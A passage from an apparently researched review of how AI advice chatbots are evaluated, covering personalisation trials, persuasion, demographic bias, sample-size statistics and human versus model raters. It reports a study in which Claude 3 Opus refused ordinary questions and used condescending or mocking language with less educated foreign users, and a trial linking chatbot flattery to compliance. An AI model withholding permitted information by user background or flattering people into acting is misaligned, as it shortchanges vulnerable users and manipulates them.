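The instructions also changed GPT-4o's role as well as how actionable its advice was. The general version told it to behave like a good friend, and the actionable version told it to behave like a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician. If people like specific steps but prefer a friendly manner, the two effects could have cancelled out.

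A stronger experiment would first confirm that the two kinds of answer differ. Raters could judge whether each answer tells the person what to do, when and how, and the researchers could then compare clear cases of each kind. Until someone does this, the trial's null result is better evidence of how GPT-4o tends to answer than of whether actionable advice helps.

### Personalisation

Of the three changes, only adding personal information raised the share of people who reported following the advice. The share rose by 4.1 percentage points, or about one extra person in 24, and the interval barely excluded zero. At follow-up, well-being was 0.05 higher with the extra information than without it, but no higher than in the hobby group.

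The extra information did not make the chatbot give advice more often, so the suggestions may have fitted people's lives better. This would be consistent with protection motivation theory, since joining a gym is harder for someone with two jobs, and a chatbot that has been told about the jobs can suggest something easier. But the trial didn't test this explanation, and knowing someone's age and mood scores is less useful than knowing the one obstacle that stops them from acting, such as a lost phone number.

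*Tailored to you*, from September 2026, compared two kinds of personalisation with none. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and another received a profile based on a long survey. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to act than the group without personalisation. The gap was 0.34 points for the group whose chatbot had a memory and 0.39 for the group whose chatbot had a survey profile. Willingness then rose in all three groups. It rose fastest in the survey group, whose gap had roughly halved by the fifth day.

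The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. This can't explain the result for the chatbot with a memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. However, that chatbot and the survey chatbot had the same written guidance on personalising their replies. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of this guidance may be responsible, and this seems more likely because the two gaps were so similar.

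The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one measured reported action after a single conversation about health, work or relationships, and the other measured intention after each of five conversations about relationships only. Together, they suggest that adding personal data has a small effect, and its direction may depend on how the developer tells the model to use the data. Neither study supports the common assumption that memory makes a chatbot far more influential, at least within a few days.

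### When encouragement becomes pressure

Anything that makes people more likely to follow good advice could also make them more likely to follow bad advice, or advice that suits someone else. Developers have some control over this influence. *Tailored to you* cites a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that tailoring arguments to the individual had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy.

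Protection motivation theory offers one way to distinguish informing people from pressuring them, because each of its parts is a belief that can be more or less accurate. If the bus driver thinks there is almost no chance of another break-in and the real chance is one in five, telling him the real chance corrects a mistake. Telling him that another break-in is certain would probably do more to make him act, but it would replace one false belief with another. Exaggerating how well a protective step works or hiding its drawbacks would also mislead him.

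A chatbot can pressure people with true statements, so checking its accuracy isn't enough. It could list every danger of ignoring its advice and leave out the drawbacks of following it, or repeat the same warning until the person gives in. A person may also have a good reason to refuse. The abuse survivor whose husband paid the phone bill was right to worry about getting a separate plan, and a chatbot that treated her reluctance as a lack of motivation could have put her in danger. It should have asked what worried her and been ready to change its advice.

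Flattery is a less obvious form of pressure. In the UK trial, people were more likely to report following advice when the chatbot had flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. This link appeared only when the researchers split a broader measure of sycophancy into its parts; the broader measure showed no clear effect. The link may also arise because cheerful, motivated people draw more compliments from a chatbot and are more likely to follow advice anyway. But a company that trained a model to maximise how often people follow its advice could easily end up rewarding flattery.

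Reminders are harder to judge. Owens and colleagues describe a person facing eviction whom ChatGPT urged in every session to contact a law firm that works for free. The person may have needed that persistence. But ChatGPT had also wrongly counted caregiver grants as income, and if it had pressed that mistake as persistently, the person might have lost help they were entitled to.

A chatbot can also gain influence by becoming the adviser people turn to first. *Tailored to you* reports that, after five days, people in two of its three groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The study had no group without a chatbot, so something other than the conversations may have caused the change. If the conversations did cause it, they would remove one of the best protections against bad advice, which is hearing a friend's objections to it.

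Evaluators could test whether encouragement merely pressures people by adding the same encouragement to correct and incorrect advice. If it raises the share of people who act from 50% to 65% in both cases, it is making them more compliant without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It could still benefit the group if the advice is nearly always right. A better message would give people reasons they could check against what they know about their own lives, so more of them would follow correct advice and no more would follow incorrect advice.

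## How results differ by literacy, language and circumstances

A chatbot that helps people on average may help some a great deal and others hardly at all. Suppose the thief who took over the bus driver's email account also breaks into a retired network engineer's. She tells the chatbot that her recovery number no longer works but that she still has a computer she has used for the account. The driver writes, "Someone got into my email, what do I do?" Only her message includes the fact the chatbot needs. If he adds that he left school at 15, the chatbot may also answer him differently, with simpler words or fewer options. Even if they both get the same twelve steps, he will probably give up at the second, while she skips ahead to the ninth.

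People can therefore get unequal results because they ask differently, because the model answers them differently, or because they make different use of the same answer. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Cause of the difference | What researchers vary | What they keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Who wrote the message | The model and the person's circumstances |
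| Answering | The description of the user | The question |
| Use | The reader | The answer |

### Different ways of asking

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and then request advice on spending and on investing. The 952 usable descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned an amount in dollars.

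The researchers estimated how these messages would affect people's finances by simulating people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation picked a message from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced any figures with the simulated person's own, and sent it to GPT-5.2. Another model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random events such as job losses and stock market falls then changed the person's finances before the next year.

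The researchers ran the simulation separately with messages from different groups, keeping the random events the same:

| Whose messages | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Less saving |
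| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less money in stocks |

*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), Stanford's summary of the research, reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation, so the advice they got was less personalized. Women more often used words such as "grocery" and "loan", while men more often used words such as "portfolio" and "crypto".

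Advice that leads to less wealth isn't necessarily worse. Stocks earn more on average but can lose value, so a cautious person might reasonably accept a smaller expected sum. Saving more isn't always better either, because GPT-5.2 already recommended spending less in retirement than is optimal in economic theory. The advice would also have improved on what many people do now. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, while about 40% of the real respondents, of all ages, had less.

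For one person asking once, chance matters more than these group differences. When GPT-5.2 received the same message five times, the share of wealth it recommended putting in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). Women's messages led to a share 2.9 points lower than men's. But over decades of asking, a gap that always runs in the same direction adds up, while random variation tends to cancel out.

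The researchers also tried a structured message that gave all the relevant facts and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser. Its advice then relied less on round-number rules and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss, although it still rarely told people to rebalance their investments. A chatbot that asked everyone for the same facts might reduce the disadvantage for people who don't know what to mention.

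People who know what to tell an AI may still struggle to put it into English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, from very poor to excellent, and compared the responses of 34 models with downloadable weights. Fluency had five dimensions, including vocabulary, organisation and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), each scored on a four-point scale. A one-point rise in a dimension was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points.

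The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they tended to match a request's weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This matters most to someone who wants help writing a letter because their English is poor. The study tested only writing tasks, so the effect on health or security advice could be different. Missing content may also explain part of the effect, because one of the five dimensions was how well the request developed its ideas.

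### The same question from a different user

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tests whether models respond differently when different users ask the same question. The researchers put short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They used 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They ran every test four times on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024.

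One comparison used biographies that differed as little as possible apart from education and country. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
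| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's accuracy on the science questions fell by 2.4 points when the American user had little education, but by 25.5 points when the Iranian user did. This is the most worrying result, and a study that included only Americans would have missed the larger drop.

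The size of the drop also depended on the biographies used. With another set, Claude got about 80% of the science questions right for less educated Iranians, still far below its usual 96%. GPT-4's score barely changed in the comparison above, but with the other set its science score fell by two to three points for less educated users from every country.

Llama 3's results look less like prejudice. It did worse on science for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, and it did better on TruthfulQA with most of the biographies than with none. Llama 3 is a small model, and an irrelevant biography may have distracted it.

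In separate tests of the effect of English proficiency, all three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described a non-native speaker. The largest overall drop was for users described as both non-native speakers and less educated.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. Claude withheld answers on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and drugs, though it answered the same questions correctly for other users. The researchers examined refusals by hand and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. Some responses imitated broken English.

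Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. The training data may contain prejudice against non-native speakers, and training on human ratings may have taught models to withhold information when an answer seems likely to mislead the user. In some refusals, Claude said it couldn't give a confident answer because of the background the user had shared. These cautious-sounding refusals leave people who have fewer other sources with less information than everyone else.

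Few people write a paragraph about their education before asking a chatbot a question, but some chatbots now remember personal details from earlier conversations, which could have a similar effect without the user noticing. The questions also came from exams, so the results don't directly measure the quality of advice.

### Tests of newer models

Companies have replaced all three of those models. Choukhmane and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 is more recent and closer to real advice. They took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Because the label was random, any effect it had came from the model and not from differences in what men and women write.

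Messages written by women lowered the recommended share of wealth in diversified stock funds by 0.96 percentage points, regardless of the label attached. The label "I am a woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the combined 1.5-point gap therefore came from differences in the messages themselves, and one-third from the AI's response to the label. Race labels made almost no difference, but the researchers warn that names or dialect might still have an effect.

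Other evidence suggests that some current chatbots vary their advice by race or gender. Quartz (2026) reports on a study that tested seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by changing only the race and gender of the person heading a household. Some of them gave different guidance on matters such as emergency savings.

Models can respond differently when users state their identity than when their language suggests it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often. When the instruction was in African American English and didn't mention race, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers had a more negative tone, especially on politics and religion. Poole-Dayan's biographies may therefore be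 a poor guide to how models treat people whose background shows only in their writing. But Haq and Saldías used only one invented instruction in each dialect, so their result may depend on its wording.

The direction of the bias can also vary. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a medical version of Llama predicted drug side effects more accurately for less educated users than for those with postgraduate degrees, even though a drug's side effects don't depend on the user's education.

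The evidence on languages other than English is mixed. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Because a language model scored the answers, the researchers checked whether it was biased against Hindi text. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, which suggests the Hindi answers really were worse.

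By contrast, *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found no detectable overall difference between Persian and English for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But answers to up to a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong when the language changed. If overall accuracy was the same, about half of those were right only in Persian and half only in English. Each model answered each question only once per language, so some answers would probably have switched even without a change of language. The questions were about engineering, where both versions share the same mathematics, so accuracy could differ more between languages on questions about a rash or a rent dispute.

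None of these newer tests repeats the comparison by education and country that produced Claude 3 Opus's worst results. There is good evidence that some newer models still answer differently depending on who is asking, but not that they still fail less educated foreign users as badly as Claude 3 Opus did.

### Adaptation or stereotyping

Some differences between answers are desirable, since a doctor and a person who left school early may need different explanations of the same illness. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models adjust in this way by telling GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to play a doctor giving a patient a diagnosis. The 156 versions of the prompt varied the patient's age, sex, region, education and illness.

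The explanations scored at roughly grade 9 to 13 across five readability formulas, above the grade 6 to 8 that the researchers give as the usual target. But both models adapted to the patient's education. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, Claude's explanations rose from grade 6.8 for patients with a high-school education or less to grade 12.1 for those with a medical degree, and GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. The patient's region and sex made little difference.

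Claude was probably adapting partly to age, because the least educated group included children of 8 and 12, who account for 12 of its 60 versions. If Claude wrote at grade 4 for the children, its average for the adults in that group would be grade 7.5, compared with 6.8 for the whole group. That is still much easier than the version for doctors.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 also rated the explanations, including their own, and judged the ones for doctors to be less emotionally warm. A doctor who has just been diagnosed with pancreatic cancer is also a frightened patient, so giving them less sympathy because of their job looks more like stereotyping than adapting to their needs, though it might suit a doctor who wants the facts quickly.

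Yao and colleagues didn't measure whether the simpler explanations kept the important facts. Measuring this would help distinguish adapting the language from giving some people less information. Suppose a model answers the same question for two users, and its reading level falls from grade 11 to grade 7 for the less educated one. If both answers contain 90% of the essential facts, the model has adapted its language, but if the simpler one contains only 70%, the model has also left out information. Simplification can remove facts unintentionally, as Qiu and colleagues found with answers about cholesterol drugs.

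Sometimes the facts in the advice should differ too. Someone with no savings needs different financial advice from someone with a large pension, and a person who can't drive shouldn't be told to drive to a clinic. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that models were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, so giving everyone the same answer isn't always fair. But a detail should change the recommendation only if it is relevant to the decision. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) argues that good advice considers a person's full context instead of reacting to the most obvious cues.

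The gender labels are a borderline case. Women may be more cautious investors on average, so GPT-5.2 could be making a reasonable guess. Women also live longer on average, but that seems to be a reason for them to build up more savings. Gender is still a poor guide to how much risk a particular woman is willing to take, and a chatbot can ask her.

Education is also a poor guide to what someone will understand. A bus driver might understand a technical manual, while a professor might have no idea what a recovery code is. Leaving out an option can do more harm than giving too little detail, because a professor who gets too simple an answer can see that it lacks detail and ask for more, while someone who isn't told about an option may never learn that it exists. A sensible default would therefore be to write plainly for everyone, keep the essential facts and offer further detail, and to adapt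 more when the user's questions show what they need.

### Different use of the same answer

There is much less evidence about what different people do with identical advice. Guidroz and colleagues excluded people whose main language was not English, and the Oxford researchers used education and fluency to check for confounding, not to find out whom the chatbots helped. There is even less evidence on age and disability. An online trial with typed answers may include few people who use a screen reader or rely on a relative to read replies to them.

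The Italian study of discharge letters by Bert and colleagues is one of the more useful exceptions. GPT-4's rewrite of the one letter they tested cut the gap in median comprehension between people with and without a healthcare background from two points to half a point.

A small study in Singapore shows that language can affect both how people ask a chatbot for help and whether they can use its replies. For *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, Teng (2026) interviewed seven migrant women who cared for older people and watched them use a chatbot. Three had difficulty writing detailed messages in English at first and were more comfortable in their own languages. Four managed with short or broken English, and one said the chatbot could "reply a long long thing that is correct". But another participant didn't understand some of the words in its replies.

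This suggests that models can be better at understanding imperfect English than at writing English that everyone can follow. The study had only seven participants, so it can't show how common either experience is. The chatbot offered emotional support and declined to give medical, legal or financial advice, so the women had no recommended treatment or legal step to carry out.

### Why averages hide gaps

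Suppose researchers test a security chatbot on two groups of equal size, one with high literacy and one with low literacy. Without the chatbot, 60% of the high-literacy group and 40% of the low-literacy group recover their accounts. With it, the figures are 80% and 40%. The average rises from 50% to 60%, but only the high-literacy group, which was already doing better, benefits.

Reporting results for each group is often not enough to show whether the effects differ, because a trial large enough to measure the average effect can be far too small to compare the effects in two groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains this problem, where an "interaction" is a difference between the effects in two groups.

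Suppose N people take part, half of them get the chatbot, and each half contains equal numbers from the two groups. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies from person to person. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people, is:

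√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The difference between the two groups' effects depends on four averages, each based on only N/4 people:

√(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in effect between groups is twice that of the overall effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect itself. If the difference is half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which takes 16 times the sample.

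For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovering an account, σ is about 50 percentage points when roughly half of people succeed. If the chatbot raises success by 10 points overall, detecting that takes (2.8 × 2 × 50 / 10)² = 784 people. Detecting the difference between the groups can take many more:

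| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | 784 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | 3,136 |
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | 12,544 |

A trial of 784 people could therefore detect an extreme gap like the one in the security example, but would probably miss a smaller one that still matters. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* uses stricter assumptions and also shows that the required sample quadruples each time the difference halves, from 664 to 2,656 and then 10,624.

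Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, calculated that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an equally large difference between groups. For a difference half that size, the chance is about 10%. The few trials that find such a small difference will usually exaggerate it. In the example with 784 people, significant results would show a true difference of 5 points as about 17 points on average.

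The largest comprehension trial is also too small to reliably detect a difference between literacy groups. Among readers who could look back at the text, Guidroz and colleagues estimated a gain of 3.9 points from simplification, with a standard error of about 1.2. If half of those readers had high literacy and half had low literacy, the standard error of the difference between their gains would be about 2.4 points. The trial would then have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference as large as the whole 3.9-point gain.

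Detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes more participants when one group is small. If only 10% of participants have low literacy, detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about 11 times the original sample, compared with four times when the groups are equal in size. Researchers can reduce the number needed by recruiting a higher proportion of people with low literacy.

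To find out whether a chatbot works better for one group than another, researchers should test the difference between the groups rather than test each group separately. The chatbot might have a significant effect in one group and a slightly smaller, non-significant effect in the other, which is weak evidence that it works better for the first. In simulations, Brookes and colleagues found that separate tests gave a significant result in only one group between 7% and 64% of the time, depending on the trial. If a small trial finds no significant difference between groups, that doesn't show that the chatbot works equally well for everyone.

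Even when a trial is small, researchers can publish the estimated effect and its uncertainty for each group so that others can combine the results. Four trials of 784 people that measured literacy and outcomes in the same way would together have the 3,136 people needed to detect a 10-point difference.

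## Who should judge: experts, lay raters, affected people and models

Most researchers can't run trials large enough to compare groups of users, so they ask a person or a language model to judge the answers instead. What they find depends on who does the judging. Suppose five judges assess the twelve-step reply to the bus driver, whose recovery codes went to a phone number he had given up:

| Judge | What the judge sees | What researchers ask | Likely to notice | Likely to miss |
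|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security expert | The question and reply | Is it correct and complete? | An outdated or missing step | That he no longer has the number |
| Lay rater | The question and reply | Is it clear, and could you follow it? | Jargon, or too many steps | A wrong step that sounds sensible |
| Someone who has lost an account | The same, plus their own experience | Would this have helped you? | A code sent to a number they no longer have | A wrong step they never tried |
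| Auto-rater | The question, reply and rubric | Which criteria does it meet? | A listed fact that is absent | A problem the rubric doesn't mention |
| Simulated user | A script and the conversation | Ask for help, then say what you would do | A question the chatbot never asks | Confusion the script doesn't describe |

### What experts, clients and models look for

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared the criteria that different judges write. The judges were five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor, and five language models. Each wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as one from a woman with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, who wanted dietary advice. They then read three chatbot answers to each request and added or revised criteria.

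These are the average numbers of criteria per judge on four nutrition topics, before and after reading the answers:

| Topic | Dietitians | Clients | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Whether the answer is understandable | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
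| Layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The clients wrote nothing about whether a diet was safe, and the models wrote nothing about asking questions. Failing to ask for missing facts is one of the main weaknesses of health chatbots, and a rubric that relied on either group could have left it out. The dietitians wrote nothing about clarity or layout at first, but commented on them at length after reading some answers. They evidently cared about being understood but needed an example to prompt them.

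Some of the experts' criteria conflicted with the models'. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", while a model's criterion called for explaining how it relates to refined grains. A maths teacher wanted a hint to stop after one step, but a model's criterion called for the next steps as well.

The models also tended to base their later criteria on whatever was in the answers. A rubric written this way can reward a mistake. By contrast, a dietitian who read an answer recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling added a criterion against both.

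Szymanski and colleagues propose using all three groups at different stages. It makes sense for experts to write factual criteria before they see any answers, and for users to add criteria afterwards about what they couldn't follow. But the study had only five judges of each kind per field, and nine of the ten clients had a university degree. The models were from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer ones might write better criteria.

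### Which advice raters prefer

Raters can also compare whole answers without a rubric. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, including teachers, personal trainers and human resources staff. The researchers call them experts but acknowledge that the word may not strictly apply.

The raters read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each of the 50 posts had four replies: the highest-voted comment, another popular comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters didn't know who had written which. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as how effective it was likely to be. They then ranked the four replies twice, once by overall effectiveness and once by likely benefit over several months.

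GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored higher than the highest-voted comments on all six qualities. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where raters thought GPT-5 was slightly less focused on pleasing the person. The two models ranked about equally overall. GPT-4o ranked higher when raters considered long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 49 new raters compared versions of the top human comment and GPT-4o's reply that a language model had edited, with or without the first raters' suggestions. This time the winner depended on the question. The human comment edited without the suggestions came first overall, while GPT-4o's reply edited without them came first for long-term benefit.

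Human comments edited with the raters' suggestions came last on both questions. Length may explain this, even if the suggestions were good. These versions averaged 120 words, compared with 317 for human comments that the model edited alone, and raters may have preferred the longer replies because they looked more thorough. A person trying to change a habit might do better with a shorter reply.

Kumar and colleagues measured perceived quality, so even the ranking for long-term benefit reflects raters' predictions. Their results are good evidence that people in advice-giving jobs prefer the models' replies to popular Reddit comments, but they don't show whether those replies help more. The UK trial of GPT-4o's personal advice found little sign of a lasting benefit.

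### Dividing the questions between users, experts and developers

A person who can't judge whether medical advice is correct may still know whether it suits them. In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) therefore asked users about relevance, experts about quality and developers about technical reliability. They tried this evaluation method, QUORUM, on a GPT-4o system in a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer. The system looks for patterns in a person's sleep, mood and activities, then gives lifestyle advice.

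| Group | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 app users | Fits my situation | 3.9 out of 5 |
| | I will follow the tips | 3.9 out of 5 |
| | Right tone; right length | 4.3; 4.2 out of 5 |
| 6 cancer information specialists | Advice is correct | 4.0 out of 5 |
| | Right tone; right length | 3.7; 4.0 out of 5 |
| 2 developers | Statements about the diary match its data | 79% |
| | Advice can't be traced to the source material | 22% |

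About one in five statements about the diaries was wrong or unsupported, but neither the users nor the specialists seemed to notice serious errors. The specialists couldn't see the diaries, for privacy reasons. Users could have checked the statements, but it is easy to accept a plausible remark about how you have been sleeping. The developers judged the advice strictly, counting even harmless additions, such as examples of protein-rich foods, as untraceable. Without those additions, the untraceable share of the advice falls from 22% to 11%.

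Users noticed other problems that the specialists and developers were unlikely to find. The system told one person to seek help from friends and family. That was probably reasonable advice for most people with cancer, but this person found social activities tiring and didn't want to burden friends and family.

The users and specialists also disagreed about the language. In 22 of their 79 comments, the specialists said it was above B1, an intermediate level on the European language scale. Users who commented on the language found it easy. Ng and colleagues suspect that these users were better educated than the wider range of patients the specialists see. If so, both groups could be right about the readers they had in mind, and the developers should test the app on people who read less well before deciding its language is simple enough.

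### When raters disagree

Researchers often treat disagreement between raters as error and remove it by averaging the ratings or by having the raters discuss each case until they agree. This is sensible for questions of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, because if two pharmacists disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But two readers who disagree about whether they can follow an answer may both be right, since each is judging their own understanding.

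The specialists in the QUORUM study agreed much more about correctness than about length or tone. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.60 for correctness, 0.27 for length and 0.15 for tone. The abuse survivors who rated chatbot advice also disagreed, partly because their circumstances differed.

A mean rating can hide these differences. Suppose 100 people rate two answers from 1, "I couldn't follow this at all", to 5, "I could follow this easily":

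| | People who gave 1 | People who gave 4 | People who gave 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 25 | 0 | 75 | 4.0 |

A quarter of the readers couldn't follow answer B, but a developer who looked only at the mean ratings would think the answers were equally good. If most of those 25 people have low literacy, answer B may be failing a whole group of users. Publishing the share of people at each literacy level who gave low scores would show this.

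Some low ratings are careless. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people to rate the answer again a week later. If the same 25 people give it a 1 both times, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Asking them what they would do first after reading the answer is a better check.

A small group of raters can miss the problem. If a quarter of readers can't follow an answer, a random group of n raters has a 0.75ⁿ chance of including none of them, which is 42% for three raters, 24% for five and 6% for ten. Online panels may also include too few people with low literacy. If only 5% of an online panel would have trouble with the answer, ten raters drawn at random from it have a 60% chance of including none of those people.

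### How the question affects the rating

The same kind of rater can also give different results when asked in a different way. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six methods: four that produce numbers, plus written comments and interviews. Twenty people judged the honesty and comprehensibility of eight texts by four language models. Each person used one of the numerical methods, so each of those had only five raters. Everyone could also write comments and was interviewed.

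The researchers estimated how many people each numerical method would need to compare the four models, and how much it would cost to pay them €12 an hour:

| Method | Rater's task | Average time | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Score each text from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Agreement | Say whether each text meets each criterion | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
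| Best-worst | Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Pairwise | Pick the better of two texts | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

Direct rating was by far the cheapest method. A five-point score plausibly gives more information than a yes or no, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain because the estimates come from five raters per method.

GPT-4 ranked first with every method, while the order of the other three models varied. The rankings from pairwise choices and best-worst choices were uncorrelated. With so few models and raters, some of the variation between methods could be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in a ranking.

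Interviews showed that nine of the 20 participants had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. Some thought they needed to know what the writer intended, which is hard to establish when the writer is a language model. Participants also struggled to separate overlapping criteria, such as readability and fluency. They still had to give an answer, so the average scores would not have shown their uncertainty. A more concrete question, such as whether the text contains a claim missing from its source, would probably have been easier to answer.

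### Language models as judges

Auto-raters are much faster than people. Szymanski's team cites a comparison by Hymel and colleagues in which a language model worked about 720 times as fast as human experts. But speed is useful only if the model's judgments can substitute for those of the people it replaces. HelpBench's auto-rater, for example, matched experts more closely on facts than on delivery.

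Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and 20 lay people. The judges chose between answers by GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in each field. The researchers also tried telling GPT-4 to act as an expert.

| Who agreed with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
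|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

Two judges tossing coins would agree half the time, so 64% agreement is not much better than chance. The experts' agreement with one another was also far from perfect, which limits how well any judge could have matched them.

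GPT-4's judgments were closer to lay people's than to experts'. The researchers suggest that this is because developers mostly train models on lay people's preferences. Prompting GPT-4 to act as an expert moved its judgments slightly towards the experts' and away from lay people's. But each field had only 25 questions, so a single question could account for a four-point change.

In the judges' explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred simple, well-organised ones. One psychologist liked a short list of symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and extra information could cause needless worry. GPT-4 also overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful.

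GPT-4 is now very old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well current models judge. But the preference for detail is worth checking in any auto-rater, because it would favour the long answers that people in several studies found overwhelming. Training a chatbot to score well with such an auto-rater could make it worse for users.

Developers can also choose poor criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that built an educational chatbot and used a language model to score it. Some members noticed that the automated scores were inconsistent. The technical lead described trying different criteria to find ones that separated the models being compared. Such criteria help a team pick a model, but they may not matter to students, and the team could overlook a criterion that matters a great deal because every model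 fails it.

### Judging an answer without knowing the user

An auto-rater's score also depends on what information it has about the person asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann and colleagues tested this with health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions were general and contained no personal details.

One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The answer recommended a moderate calorie deficit, regular exercise and eating at least 1,200 calories a day. This advice is fairly harmless for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

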